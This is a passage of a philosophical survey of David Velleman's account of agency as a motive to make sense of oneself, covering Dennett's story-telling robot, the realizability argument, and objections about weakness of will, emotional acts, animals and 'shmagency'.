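Velleman's answer in 2004 borrows from the philosopher Nishiten Shah, who holds that when we call a state of mind a belief, we partly express our acceptance of the norm that it ought to be true. Our minds already tend to regulate such states for truth, so in accepting the norm we endorse this natural tendency and commit ourselves to following it more consistently. Velleman suggests that people similarly adopt a norm of doing what makes sense. Because the norm describes what they are already inclined to do, adopting it makes it easier for them to understand themselves, which gives them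 a further incentive to follow it.

This might explain how people come to accept the norm, but it doesn't show that they are right to. A gambler who always doubles his stake after a loss might also understand himself better once he had made this a rule, but it would still be a bad rule. Velleman also admits that fewer people accept his norm than the norm of truth, which almost everyone accepts. He blames this on a philosophical prejudice in favour of reasoning from means to ends. But those who deny that the envious man has a reason to scratch the car needn't share this prejudice. Scratching it is an excellent means to what he wants, but they object that his wanting it gives the action no support.

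Velleman's best reply is that few people are entirely spiteful. The man probably also sees himself as a tolerable neighbour, and scratching the car would be harder to understand as something such a neighbour would do, so he has a reason not to do it. If he doesn't see himself that way, Velleman has to accept that the man has a reason to scratch the car and may have none to leave it alone.

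## Agency in a creature that is not human

In the essay after *The Self as Narrator* in *Self to Self*, Velleman says his arguments "show our concept of agency to be realizable", whether or not human beings fit that concept.

It isn't obvious that anything could be an agent, so the possibility needs an argument. People can easily use words that couldn't describe anything, as children do when they talk about the biggest number. Velleman allows that "action", "choice" and "reason" might be such words. If the past causes the future, an agent seems to have only one future to bring about, and if nothing causes the future, the agent doesn't bring it about either.

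The argument from realizability can be set out in four steps:

1. Our concept of agency seems impossible to satisfy in a world where events just cause other events or happen at random.
2. Such a world could contain a creature with the motive for self-understanding, placed so that it regulates the creature's other motives.
3. This creature would satisfy the concept, because it would have an open future, produce its own behaviour and act for reasons.
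4. So the concept can be satisfied after all, and is coherent.

The creature can show that this kind of agency is possible even if it doesn't exist. Similarly, someone who doubts that a boat could sail against the wind may change his mind when he sees a drawing of how a boat can tack, even if every boat in the harbour has only oars.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. For example, someone who thinks that choosing requires a future that the past doesn't fix will say that the creature never really chooses. Hussain adds that it is hard to know what would count as success, since Velleman is neither just analysing our concept nor finding out how people work. Velleman takes a detailed example from an opponent, which makes the step easier to judge.

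### A robot that tells its own story

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992) argues in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* that a self is like a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict whether the chair will fall when someone tips it, but nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Similarly, we make sense of a person's behaviour by supposing that it comes from a single self, but Dennett thinks it is a mistake to look for that self in the brain. He also compares the self to a character in a novel.

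Dennett answers the objection that a character needs an author with a self, as Ishmael in *Moby-Dick* needed Herman Melville. He imagines a computer that writes novels and prints a story that begins "Call me Gilbert". The computer's designers didn't invent Gilbert, and Dennett stipulates that the computer isn't conscious and doesn't think. If this is possible, a character can exist without a self to create it.

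Dennett then gives the computer wheels and a camera, and the story it tells begins to match what happens to it. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, someone who looks like you soon hits Gilbert in the story. If someone locks the robot in a closet, it calls for help, and whoever lets it out gets a thank-you note from Gilbert. Dennett maintains that the robot's computer still doesn't know what it is doing, and he says the same of the human brain.

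Velleman says Dennett holds that the autonomous person is an illusion. In *Artifactual selves*, a reply to another critic, Dennett prefers to call the self an abstraction like the Equator, which isn't made of anything but which a sailor can use without being under an illusion. Dennett's disagreement with Velleman is therefore about whether anything inside a person does what we credit the self with doing.

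### The supply closet and the library

Velleman thinks that Dennett's robot, which only fits its story to its life, should also be able to fit its life to its story. A robot clever enough to send a thank-you note could also announce "I'm going into the closet" and ask people not to lock the door. It would then need to go there, because otherwise people might search the closet while it was stuck somewhere else. Someone pottering around the office at the end of the day uses the same ability when they finally say "I'm going home" because saying so will get them to leave.

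Velleman argues that Dennett already relies on this ability in his account of multiple personality disorder (now called dissociative identity disorder). Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggest that different parts of the patient's brain control speech at different times, so that listeners seem to hear different people. But patients reportedly change their posture, handwriting and projects too. If speech and movement were independent, a patient might walk like one character while talking like another, so Velleman infers that each influences the other. The case histories are weak evidence, and Dennett calls them only "putatively true", but Velleman can stipulate that the robot works this way.

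He gives the robot a narrative module that keeps the robot's story coherent and true to its life. Suppose the robot is locked in the closet, a subroutine starts looking for a way out, and the robot reports that it is getting frightened. "I'm breaking down the door" would continue the story well, while "I think I'll back up my hard disk" would not. The module therefore favours the first sentence, which adds to the robot's existing tendency to break down the door.

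Velleman's main example is a choice between two errands:

1. A subroutine for fetching new batteries starts to steer the robot towards the supply closet.
2. A member of staff has asked for a book, so another subroutine starts to steer it towards the library.
3. The narrative module records this, including which subroutines are running and where each would take the robot.
4. The module compares "I'm heading for the supply closet" with "I'm heading for the library". One of the subroutines will cause whatever the robot does, so the module looks for the action that they would best explain.
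5. If neither sentence fits better, the module records more about the robot's state and surroundings until one does.
6. The module produces that sentence. Its tendency to make the story come true strengthens the matching subroutine, and the robot sets off.

Suppose the pull towards the closet has a strength of 5, the pull towards the library has a strength of 4, and the module can add 2 to either. If the module produces "I'm heading for the library", the pull towards the library rises to 6 and the robot goes there. If it produces "I'm heading for the closet", the pull towards the closet rises to 7 and the robot goes there instead. Either sentence would make itself true, so the robot has the same kind of open future as a person whose expectations fulfil themselves. But if the batteries are nearly flat and the pull towards the closet rises to 9, "I'm heading for the library" would be false.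 The module can determine where the robot goes only if the difference between the two pulls is smaller than the amount it can add.

Within this limit, Velleman says that the module literally decides, and that Gilbert has "as much free will as a human being".

The fourth step raises a problem, because the module would make no difference if the strongest subroutine always provided the best explanation. When the pulls were 5 and 4, the module would always back the closet, where the robot would have gone anyway. So the weaker subroutine must sometimes provide the better explanation. Ward suggests how this could happen by imagining that he tells himself in the morning that he is now more of a runner than a pub-goer, and remembers this in the evening when he would rather go to the pub. Similarly, if the robot told the member of staff at nine o'clock that she would have her book by noon, going to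 the library may make more sense at eleven, even though the pull towards the closet is stronger. The robot would then side with its weaker tendency, as the tired singer did when he went to rehearsal.

Velleman concludes that the robot has a self, which is the narrator that makes its decisions. The name "Gilbert" refers to the whole robot, not the module inside it. In the story, Gilbert does things partly because he has said he will, and so does the robot. What the robot says about Gilbert is therefore true, even though the robot invents him.

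### A motive or a rule?

Velleman's robot does more than follow a rule to keep its story and its life in agreement. A robot that only ever said "I'm moving", and then moved, would follow that rule perfectly. Velleman's robot also looks for the action it can best explain, gathers more information when it can't find one, and strengthens one subroutine against another. A wish to understand oneself would have the same effects, so if that motive is whatever has these effects, the robot has it.

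Someone who thinks a creature must be able to feel its wants in order to have them will deny that the robot wants anything, including batteries. But the argument from realizability requires only that such a creature be possible, so Velleman could replace the robot with an imaginary animal that feels hunger and curiosity and is otherwise organised like the robot.

Hussain's harder objection starts from the idea that whatever follows a norm must be able to violate it. He imagines two computers playing chess, one of which sometimes makes an illegal move when the other isn't checking. We would naturally say that it cheats, but if we consider only what causes its moves, we could also say that it is playing a different game in which those moves are legal. The same problem arises if Velleman's robot says "library" every Tuesday and then rolls into the closet. It may be failing at its aim on Tuesdays,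 or it may have a slightly different aim and never fail.

Velleman can say that the engineers designed the robot to do what it says, so the Tuesday trips are faults. For creatures that nobody engineered, he counts evolution as a kind of designer. Hussain points out that Velleman set out to fit agency into a world of causes, and that he now needs purposes as well. This seems a minor problem, since biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood without doubting that it works by ordinary causes. But Velleman has then explained agency partly by purposes, which themselves need explaining.

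It is also unclear whether the robot acts for reasons. The module treats the request for a book as something that would explain a trip to the library, without having to classify it as a reason. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* argues that responding to a consideration as a reason without thinking of it as one makes sense only if we can explain reasons in other terms. Velleman's account does this, but the third step of his argument then depends on that account. Critics who deny that spite gives the envious man a reason to scratch his neighbour's car will say that the robot ranks its errands by how well it can explain them, and that acting for reasons requires more.

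Ward objects that nobody knows how to build a general desire to act reasonably. This objection concerns the second step, and the robot example partly answers it by specifying what information the module receives and how the module uses it. But the example doesn't specify how the module works out which action the subroutines would best explain, which is most of the problem.

Ward also describes a way to build an agent, but his alternative starts from the emotional patterns of stories. He imagines a creature that wants to please others and enjoys events that fit such patterns, as a baby enjoys peek-a-boo. He thinks that if it grew up among creatures who explain their behaviour, it would gradually come to want to act in ways they find intelligible. He offers this as a correction to Velleman, but if it works, it also supports the possibility claim, because it describes how a creature could acquire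 something close to the motive.

### One narrator or a colony?

Dennett and Humphrey argue that a creature can behave as if it had a central controller without having one. A termite colony builds elaborate mounds, organises foraging expeditions and raids other colonies without anything directing it. Each termite just does its own job and responds to the others, and none has a plan for the colony. Dennett and Humphrey think human beings may work in a similar way.

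Velleman's robot differs from the termite colony because it has a narrative module, which keeps a record of what the robot as a whole is doing. This record helps determine where the robot goes. No termite keeps a record of what the whole colony is doing, so no such record affects what the colony does next.

The module presumably consists of smaller parts, none of which tells a story, so there may be something like a colony inside it. Velleman can accept this because the module as a whole can still tell a story, just as a committee can run a school that no member runs alone.

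But a central narrator isn't always enough to make one agent. Suppose a town's radio station reports where the traffic is and predicts where it will go. The station knows where people want to go and chooses predictions that fit. Drivers trust it, so when it announces that traffic is moving to the ring road, they take the ring road. The station both describes and influences the town's traffic, much as the module does with the robot, but few people would call the traffic an agent.

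Velleman could answer that the drivers are already agents, and each decides whether to follow the station's advice. The robot's subroutines don't decide anything, and the module acts on them directly. This seems a good answer, but it means whether a narrator creates a single agent depends on both what it does and what it is connected to.

Dennett also cites the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's studies of patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one experiment, a patient feels a pencil inside a closed bag with his left hand. The information goes to the right half of his brain, but the left half controls speech, so he can't say what he is holding. Some patients press the point of the pencil into their palm. Pain signals reach both halves, so the left half can start guessing sharp objects, and the right half signals with a smile when a guess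 is correct. Dennett accepts Gazzaniga's suggestion that ordinary minds are also bundles of partly independent systems, and that their unity is to some extent an illusion.

The trick with the pencil looks intelligent and purposeful, though it doesn't come from the part of the brain that produces speech. If most human behaviour came about this way, people would be much less like Velleman's robot than he hopes. That would be evidence against the psychological claim, but it wouldn't show that such a robot is impossible.

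The robot also doesn't need to fit its whole existence into one story. Velleman thinks people tell many small, unconnected stories about eating a meal, answering the phone or scratching an itch. The man who types a letter today is the same person as the boy who cut his finger in 1959, but not because a single story includes both events. On Velleman's view, the narrator accounts for how a person governs himself, but not for what makes him the same person over time.

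This helps answer an objection to the idea that agents must be unified. In *Segmented Agency*, Elijah Millgram (2013) argues that human agency comes in segments, and that philosophers are wrong to expect a person to organise all his goals and judgements into one consistent pattern. A robot might spend ten years fetching books and the next ten tending a garden, with different priorities in each job. It would still be an agent in Velleman's sense as long as its narrator governed what it did in both.

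### Agency without consciousness

Dennett's robot claims to experience things and to be in charge of what it does. Velleman considers only the second claim. He sets consciousness aside as just one aspect of being a self and asks whether the robot could be a unified agent without it. When the robot reports that it is frightened, "fear" is the name of a subroutine that searches for a way out of danger. The report affects what the robot does next, but the example leaves open whether the robot feels anything.

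It also doesn't settle whether leaving the robot in the closet would be wrong. If that would be wrong because the robot would suffer, we need to know whether it can suffer. If agents deserve some consideration even when they can't suffer, the robot might deserve it too, but Velleman doesn't defend that moral claim here. We already try not to hurt some beings that lack this kind of agency, such as newborn babies, who can't explain what they are doing.

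Perhaps nothing can be an agent without being conscious. Suppose a sleepwalker mumbles "I'm going to the kitchen" and then goes there because he said so. We would hesitate to say that he decided to go. Velleman could reply that most of what the sleepwalker knows, such as that he is staying in a hotel and has no kitchen there, has no effect on what he says. The robot's module does use information about the robot's circumstances. On this view, the sleepwalker isn't an agent because he can't use what he knows, and consciousness matters only because people usually need it to use what they know.

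This is plausible, but the example doesn't establish it. It also conflicts with Velleman's claim, in a 1996 article, that action aims at *conscious* control. An unconscious robot can't have conscious control, so Velleman would have to say that some other kind of control is enough. If that is wrong, he can still make the argument from realizability by supposing that the robot is conscious, and would lose only the claim that a creature could be an agent without consciousness.

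### Other ways of being an agent

Other mechanisms might also produce an agent. Millgram says that philosophers usually claim to tell us what agency is, which implies that nothing could be an agent without fitting their theory. He says Michael Bratman makes the more modest claim that plans and policies provide a model of self-government, and that for all we know other mental structures might do as well.

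A robot could follow such a policy. Suppose it puts requests from staff first unless its batteries fall below 10% charge. The policy is stable, doesn't conflict with the robot's other policies, and determines which subroutine controls the wheels. The robot goes to the library without considering whether the trip would make sense. If this is enough for self-government, the robot is an agent without the motive, like the imaginary species of planners. That would refute the necessity claim but not the argument from realizability.

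Millgram remarks that Velleman's theory strikes everyone who meets it as "wacko", while Bratman's seems sensible. That may be a fair reaction to Velleman's theory as a description of human beings. But the possibility claim requires only that the mechanism could work in a robot, even if people probably don't have it.

Psychologists might establish that people don't have the motive for self-understanding. The argument, if its steps are sound, would still answer the objection that people can't be agents because their brains obey the laws of nature, since the robot obeys them too. But it would then give us no reason to think that people *are* agents. They might govern themselves by plans, or in some way that nobody has described yet. Or they might be like the termite colony, which only appears to have something in charge of it.

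## Actions that seem to lack the motive

Velleman's robot sets off only when its narrative module has found a sentence that fits. People seem less orderly. They do things on a dare, break resolutions they made an hour earlier, kick doors, and drive towards the office on a Saturday. In such cases the motive for self-understanding seems to play no part.

How much such cases damage Velleman's view depends on how strong his claim is. In his 1992 review of *Practical Reflection*, David Israel took Velleman to hold that the desire for self-knowledge is the central motivation in all human behaviour, which anyone who eats because he is hungry seems to refute. In his replies to critics in *Special Issue VII* (2014), a journal symposium by Clark, Schapiro and colleagues on *How We Get Along*, Velleman more modestly describes a second-order motive, concerned with how a person acts on his other motives.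 But his claim still covers every action, because he holds that someone whose movements don't aim at intelligibility, in addition to whatever else they aim at, isn't acting.

This goes further than the necessity claim, which requires only that an agent have the motive. A driver can have a standing wish to avoid accidents and still sometimes change lanes without that wish affecting what she does. So one deliberate action without the aim would refute the claim about every action, but only an agent who lacks the motive altogether would refute the necessity claim. As before, such behaviour would undermine the psychological claim only if it were common, and it wouldn't undermine the possibility claim at all.

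An agent can also try to do what makes sense and fail, just as a chess player can try to win and lose. An action that made no sense therefore doesn't show that the agent lacked the motive.

### Acting out of character

Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, argues that an agent may deliberately act in ways that fit neither her own idea of herself nor other people's ideas of her. For example, a bookkeeper who is cautious in her own eyes and her friends' might bet a month's wages on a horse. She isn't drunk or short of money, and she knows the bet is out of character.

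The bet may make sense under another description. Hazlett reports that in the 2009 book, acting in character means acting intelligibly in light of one's wants, values, convictions, habits and emotions as well as one's traits. If the bookkeeper is sick of the teasing, she may be puzzled by her action if she thinks of it as "placing a bet", but not if she thinks of it as "showing them". Most defiance is like this, because a person who sets out to upset an expectation usually has a motive for doing so.

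With her first bet, the bookkeeper may also be starting to become more daring. In the introduction to *Self to Self*, Velleman writes that a person's self-image is partly self-fulfilling, so thinking of himself as interested in jazz can help make him so. He even approves of some wishful thinking, such as believing that one is brave in order to steel one's nerves, provided the belief will come true.

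But suppose that she isn't annoyed and has no wish to be daring, and that she goes back to her umbrella the next day. Whether the bet is then a counterexample depends on what the motive requires, which Velleman describes in two ways in his reply to Clark and colleagues. He says that an agent aims to do things only if they make sense, which is a minimum standard. He also says that someone deciding between several actions aims at whichever makes *more* sense, which requires a comparison. Almost any deliberate act meets the minimum, since the bookkeeper can at least say that she felt like betting. But the bet fails the comparison, because going home with her wages would have made more sense to her. If she saw this and bet anyway, either another motive outweighed her wish to make sense or that wish played no part.

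If the motive was not at work, the bet refutes the claim that it is at work in every action. It doesn't refute the necessity claim, because she may have the motive on every other day of the year. A person who always acted out of character would be better evidence against that claim, but such a person is hard to describe. If his behavior followed a pattern, he would come to expect it of himself. Without a pattern, on Velleman's account, his self-image would begin to fall apart, and he would say that he no longer knew who he was. Someone who lived like that and didn't mind would be a real difficulty for Velleman.

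Rees has a second argument, about vice, but it concerns the standards that Velleman derives from the motive.

### Weakness of will

Schapiro's teacher, who shops online instead of grading papers, is weak-willed in the sense that she doesn't do what she resolved to do. Velleman explains such cases by the habit of self-fulfilling thought, in which people think something about themselves before it is true and rely on it to become true. The teacher thinks of herself as about to grade, which on most days would help her start. Today she lacks the disposition she is trying to act out, and she doesn't notice that her behaviour isn't following her thought.

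Schapiro suggested that someone like the teacher might say she doesn't know what she has been doing, but doubted that Velleman had this in mind. Velleman answers that it is "precisely what I have in mind". On this view, the teacher has the motive, but the process through which it normally works has broken down.

This explanation fits people who drift, but some people knowingly act against their own judgment. A man on a diet opens the fridge at midnight, says aloud that he shouldn't, and eats the cheesecake. He is a poor counterexample because he isn't puzzled by what he is doing. The motive requires only that he can explain his action, and his love of cheesecake explains it.

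Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* ("akrasia" is Greek for weakness of will), suggests a fuller explanation. Sebo argues that people have somewhat different beliefs and desires in different situations, so a person can rationally do what seems best from the standpoint of "part of me" while acting against what seems best from the more comprehensive standpoint of "me". The dieter might be doing what seems best to the part of him that has had a miserable day. Eating the cheesecake would then be intelligible, but from a narrower standpoint than the one from which he condemns it.

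The case is harder if the dieter finds eating less intelligible than shutting the fridge, and eats anyway. Velleman never claimed that the motive was the strongest one, so he can say that hunger outweighed it. But he also holds that the motive plays the role of the agent. If hunger outweighed it, then hunger overcame the man himself and moved him as the craving moved the addict. That is hard to believe of someone who fetches a plate and cuts himself a neat slice. Velleman does better to say that eating made enough sense to the dieter.

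Knowingly acting against one's better judgment therefore refutes none of the three claims, as long as the person understands what he is doing. The psychological claim would be weaker if people regularly did what made least sense to them without any resistance, because the motive would then have very little effect on what they do.

### Acts of emotion

A woman scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her rival. She doesn't believe this will hurt the rival, and she isn't trying to achieve anything. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse drew attention to such acts in 1991 and called them arational. In *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, Bloom quotes her definition, which requires that the action be intentional but not done for a reason.

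Hursthouse argued against the standard account, and *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015) defends her against followers of Hume. It argues that pairs of beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient for causing emotional actions. *The Problem of Expressive Action* describes a related challenge, that explaining such an act by a purpose rather than by the emotion is wrong.

Velleman can agree with much of this. "Because I hate her" explains the scratching much as happiness explains the whistling in his own example. The woman can therefore make sense of what she is doing even if she has no purpose in doing it. In this respect the case supports Velleman's account over the standard one.

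Hursthouse's claim still threatens Velleman's view, because he thinks the motive gives every action certain features, including being guided by reasons. If she is right, the woman acts intentionally without being guided by reasons. Velleman's answer would depend on the opening example in *How We Get Along*. You are crying uncontrollably, and then you get hold of yourself and settle down to have a good cry. He thinks you now see what you are crying about, so crying makes sense to you, and you carry on partly for that reason. If you couldn't think of anything to cry about, you would ask yourself why you were crying, and your tears would taper off. He counts the first crying as mere behaviour and the second as action.

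By this test the scratching looks like an action. The woman fetches a pair of scissors, finds the face in the photograph and aims for the eyes, so she seems to have some idea of what she is doing and why it suits her hatred. If she found herself holding scissors over a photograph with no idea why, she would probably put them down. Hursthouse could reply that the hatred explains the scratching without being a reason for it. The disagreement would then be about what a reason is, and the woman would no longer be evidence that the motive can be absent.

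Velleman's remark about tears is a prediction that isn't obviously true. People sometimes weep for no reason they can find, and failing to find one may upset them more. He would say that they never gained control of this crying, which is plausible, since people often can't stop crying even when they know the reason. The same reply would be much less plausible for someone who calmly cut up one photograph after another, choosing each with care, without knowing or caring why she was doing it. She would be a counterexample to the claim about every action. If she lived the rest of her life the same way, she would also threaten the necessity claim.

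### Habit and absorption

In 2004 Velleman wrote that an agent makes sure he knows what he is doing by not doing anything until he knows he is going to do it. Many everyday acts seem too quick for the agent to know this beforehand. Ally mentions someone who reaches up and catches a ball he didn't expect. Velleman already treats a reflex catch as less than a full action, so this example need not count against his view.

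Ally gives a harder example, borrowed from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Oscar Wilde boasted that he could make a pun on any subject. Someone suggested the queen, and Wilde replied at once that the queen is no subject. Ally uses the story against Michael Bratman's theory of plans, but it also seems to count against Velleman, because the reply was clearly Wilde's own action and he had no time to form an expectation about it.

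However, Wilde did expect to make a pun, because he had just said that he could make one on anything. He may not have known which words he would use, but people seldom know this before they speak. Velleman also seems to have relaxed his requirements. In his 1989 book, he limited people to actions that they are aware of expecting to perform, but in 2014 he called practical reasoning the conscious tip of an "unconscious iceberg".

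Ally objects to Bratman that if spontaneous acts are not intentional, then few of our routine acts are either, and acting intentionally becomes the exception in our lives. Velleman would face the same objection if he excluded brushing one's teeth and driving to work from full action. He can instead say that the motive is present during habitual acts but affects them only when something goes wrong. Suppose a driver going to the beach on a Saturday finds herself turning towards the office, says "What am I doing?" and turns round. The motive would explain why she turns round, but her desire to get to the beach would be enough to explain it.

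Complete absorption in a task is the more serious difficulty. *Control, Self, and Consciousness* discusses flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for performance in which a person is entirely immersed. Flow occurs when someone's skill matches the demands of the task, the goals are clear and feedback comes quickly. A pianist in this state may control her playing as well as she ever will while hardly thinking about herself.

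Phil Clark's symposium paper reports that Velleman concedes in *How We Get Along* that human beings can temporarily opt out of the aim of self-understanding by going to sleep, daydreaming or losing themselves in an activity. This concession makes the problem worse for Velleman, because playing a sonata, unlike sleeping, is an action. If a pianist absorbed in playing has opted out of the aim, she is acting without it, and the claim that every action has that aim is false.

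Velleman could make the weaker claim that the pianist counts as acting because the motive is ready to take over if she loses her place. This protects the necessity claim, since she still has the motive, and it also fits the case of the driver. But then an action can be fully the agent's own even if the motive contributed nothing to it at the time, whereas Velleman had argued that the motive's contribution was what made the action hers.

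### Animals and small children

In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) describes a hungry cat that begins to stalk a pigeon. The cat sees a large dog approaching, gives up the chase, and lies in the sun watching until the dog has moved away. O'Brien supposes that the cat can't treat the dog as a reason for retreating, compare alternatives or think about itself. She still argues that the cat belongs to a general category of intentional agents, because it has desires and adjusts its behaviour when circumstances change. She contrasts it with a bee that keeps flying towards nectar whatever evidence it has of a barrier.

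The cat would refute the necessity claim if "agent" meant an agent of this general kind. Velleman replies that behaviour can have a goal without being full action. He also uses this distinction to separate the reflex catch from the deliberate one, so he didn't invent it just to deal with cats. O'Brien herself notes that philosophers who write about autonomy assume that some agents fall short of it, so she and Velleman can both be right about the cat.

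Velleman lists signs of full action other than regulation by the motive. Agents know what they are doing, choose between alternatives, commit themselves in advance and respond to reasons. Without these other signs, the reply would be empty, because "full action" would simply mean behaviour that the motive regulates and the necessity claim would be true by definition. With them, an animal could be a counterexample. Suppose an ape hesitated between two sticks, chose the longer one, and carried it all day to a termite mound that it opened in the evening. If further study showed that apes had all the signs of full action but no interest in understanding themselves, Velleman would have to give up the necessity claim. He could keep the psychological claim, which is only about human beings.

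O'Brien also describes a hungry child who reaches for an apple but hesitates when her friend frowns and starts to protest. The child thinks that the apple is her friend's and that taking it would be wrong, and after more thought she decides to leave it. Unlike the cat, she sees two options and treats a fact as a reason. She can also think about herself, so she has some self-conception. But a child of four may have almost no view of her own traits, and she seems to leave the apple because it belongs to her friend, not because she would find it puzzling to take it.

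Velleman could say that the four-year-old needs very little self-understanding to make sense of what she does. She knows that she wants the apple and whose it is. He could add that her conduct only approximates the paradigm of action. Neither answer addresses her reason for stopping. On his account, the fact that the apple is her friend's can influence her only by affecting what she could make sense of doing, which is a lot to attribute to a four-year-old. If she can deliberate and decide without any such concern, she is a counterexample to the necessity claim. The psychological claim would need only a small change, since Velleman could restrict it to people old enough to have a view of themselves.

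### What could count against the account

Suppose a man walks out of his own wedding. If he can explain why, Velleman can say that leaving made sense to him. If he can't explain it but felt some pull to stay, Velleman can say that another motive outweighed his wish to do what made sense to him. If he had no explanation and felt no pull, Velleman can say that he wasn't governing what he did. Each answer is reasonable in some cases. But if Velleman can choose among them after hearing the story, nothing the man did could have counted against Velleman's view.

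Velleman also has some latitude in how he interprets "makes sense". In the same symposium, Justin D'Arms imagines a man who laughs at a woman's weak story because he finds her attractive. His laughter is perfectly intelligible, although the story isn't funny by his own standards. D'Arms worries that a defender of Velleman who denied that the laughter made sense would be using judgements about what deserves a laugh to decide what is intelligible, whereas Velleman wanted to use intelligibility to explain what deserves a laugh.

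Velleman's reply to a simpler case of D'Arms's supports the worry. A drunk man laughs at a joke while judging that it isn't funny, and Velleman says that, given this judgement, the laughter doesn't make sense. Yet the drink explains the laughter well, and the man may know that he is drunk. Habits raise the same problem. If they are among the things that make an action intelligible, a man who touches every lamp-post on his way to work can make sense of doing so by saying that he always does, even though he has no idea why.

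The account can rule something out only if Velleman settles three things before he looks at a case. First, he has to judge how much sense an action makes by comparing it with the alternatives, given what the person already believed about himself. Otherwise the bookkeeper's bet could become the intelligible choice merely because she made it. Second, he has to recognise full action by signs other than the motive. Third, he has to accept that when something outweighs the motive, the person will normally hesitate, feel uneasy or wonder what he is doing. Under these conditions, a person would count against the necessity claim if he planned ahead, chose calmly and gave reasons, but all his life took the option he could least explain and never felt uneasy about it. If many people were like him, the psychological claim would also be false.

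Few people seem to be like him, but this is weak support for Velleman, because anyone who acts on his desires and knows what they are will mostly do things he can explain, whether or not he cares about explaining them. Velleman thinks the motive is hard to see in ordinary life because it normally brings people's behaviour into line with their ideas of themselves, leaving no gap to notice. Psychologists therefore have to create a gap, for instance by leading people to believe something untrue about themselves and watching what they do.

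## Whether an agent could do without the motive

Velleman claims that every possible agent must have the motive, not just every human being, because he wants there to be some reasons that apply to everyone, whatever else they want.

His difficulty is that, like Bernard Williams, he ties a person's reasons to their motives. Katsafanas illustrates the problem with Allen, who wants to murder his uncle. Allen would get an inheritance and revenge for old slights, has no qualms about hurting people, and is sure nobody will catch him. All his motives favour the murder, yet most of us think he has a reason not to commit it. If that reason exists whatever Allen wants, then, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie complained, the world would have to contain demands unlike anything else we know of, and it is hard to see how they could move Allen.

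Velleman avoids the problem by making such demands part of the practical point of view instead. Phil Clark's *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* traces this idea to Williams's own work. Williams thought Kant was wrong to suppose that moral demands were objective in this way, but he found the idea intelligible.

If every agent must have the motive for self-understanding, reasons based on it apply to everyone who can have reasons. They would apply to Allen whatever else he wanted, unless he were a creature to which no reasons apply, such as a wasp.

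Clark points out that a universal motive makes universal reasons possible but doesn't guarantee them. Perhaps all agents want to make sense to themselves, but what makes sense always depends on wants they don't share, as it did for the honest son and the habitual liar. Velleman therefore needs both a motive that every agent must have and some reasons that rest on that motive alone.

### One aim or many?

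Clark accepts Velleman's account of action and reasons for the sake of argument, but denies that it implies a motive common to all agents. He compares acting with searching. Anyone who searches for his keys wants to find his keys, and anyone who searches for her dog wants to find her dog. It doesn't follow that all searchers want to find the same thing, or that they all have a general wish to find things. A few people do have such a wish, and might look for the world's largest frying pan just to have found something, but most people who search for their keys only want their keys.

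Clark then imagines that he is making shrimp Alfredo and sighing as he does so. On Velleman's account, the cooking is an action because he is trying to cook in a way that makes sense, while the sighing is mere behaviour. But this aim concerns only the cooking. He isn't trying to make sense of his sighs, and someone who has never heard of shrimp Alfredo can be an agent without any aims about it. Clark concludes that Velleman has established only the first of these claims, although he needs the second:

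- Whenever someone acts, he aims to make sense in doing that particular thing.
- Every agent has a general aim of making sense, and his particular aims come from it.

The missing premise is that the particular aims come from a general one. Clark suggests why people might overlook this gap. Anyone who expects to lose things hopes to find them, so perhaps all searchers do share a wish for their searches to succeed. But a person has this wish because he foresees the searches, and it isn't why he searches. Velleman needs a motive that deliberation can start from, so this wish won't help him.

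In his reply to Clark and colleagues, Velleman says that Clark adds something to his theory by having the cook try to make sense *as regards shrimp Alfredo*, when the cook is just trying to make sense. If the cook had first had to choose between shrimp Alfredo and an omelette, he would have wanted to make whichever dish made more sense, and that aim couldn't have been about shrimp Alfredo alone. Velleman also thinks that searching is a bad comparison. Someone who wonders whether to look for an old umbrella may not yet want to find it. But as soon as he wonders whether to do something, he aims to do it only if it makes sense, and he can fulfil that aim by not doing it.

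This is a good reply for a single choice, because nobody can compare two dishes using an aim that concerns only one of them. But the cook might have one aim tonight, about dinner, and a new one tomorrow, about whether to take the bus. Clark could then raise his objection again about choices instead of actions. Velleman can answer that people have a general wish to understand the world, which they apply to themselves, and that this explains why the same kind of aim recurs. That is a reason to think human beings have a general aim, but not that every possible agent must have one. The need to compare options also doesn't show that agents compare them by intelligibility, since the planners could choose the dish that fits their plans.

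It might seem not to matter whether the aim is general. Clark quotes Velleman as writing in 2000 that a believer need not aim at "truths in general", but only at answering the particular question correctly. Evidence still bears on the belief of anyone who asks that question. Similarly, a standard of making sense could apply to everyone who faces a choice, even if each person had a new aim each time.

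But suppose a man never considers whether to visit his sick mother. If he has a general aim of doing what makes sense, he can already have a reason to visit her. If he acquires the aim only when he considers the question, he seems to have no reason until then, and his thoughtlessness excuses him.

### Why be an agent?

In his 2006 article "Agency, Shmagency", David Enoch concedes more to Velleman than Clark does. He grants, for the sake of argument, that nothing without the motive is an agent, and asks why anyone should care about being an agent.

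In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) explains the objection using chess. The aim of checkmate determines which move is best for a chess player. But if the building is about to collapse, the player should run, even if advancing the rook would be the best move. The standards of chess matter to someone only if he has a reason to play, and chess itself doesn't give him one. Enoch thinks that the standards of agency likewise matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent.

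Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without the aim that agents must have. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes the shmagent's speech, which begins "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like". The shmagent adds that he is perfectly happy not to be an agent. Enoch wrote the speech to answer Christine Korsgaard, who thinks agents aim to constitute themselves as unified beings, but Allen could say the same to Velleman. If Velleman told him that agents must want to make sense to themselves, Allen could reply that he would rather be something else. Velleman could then tell him only that *if* he has a reason to be an agent, he has a reason to do what makes sense.

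One answer is that nobody can avoid being an agent. Korsgaard calls agency "our plight" and observes that choosing not to act is itself something a person does. Silverstein replies that people stop being agents every time they fall asleep. They may have to act in order to stop acting, but he argues that this doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to do something in his office in order to leave it doesn't trap him there.

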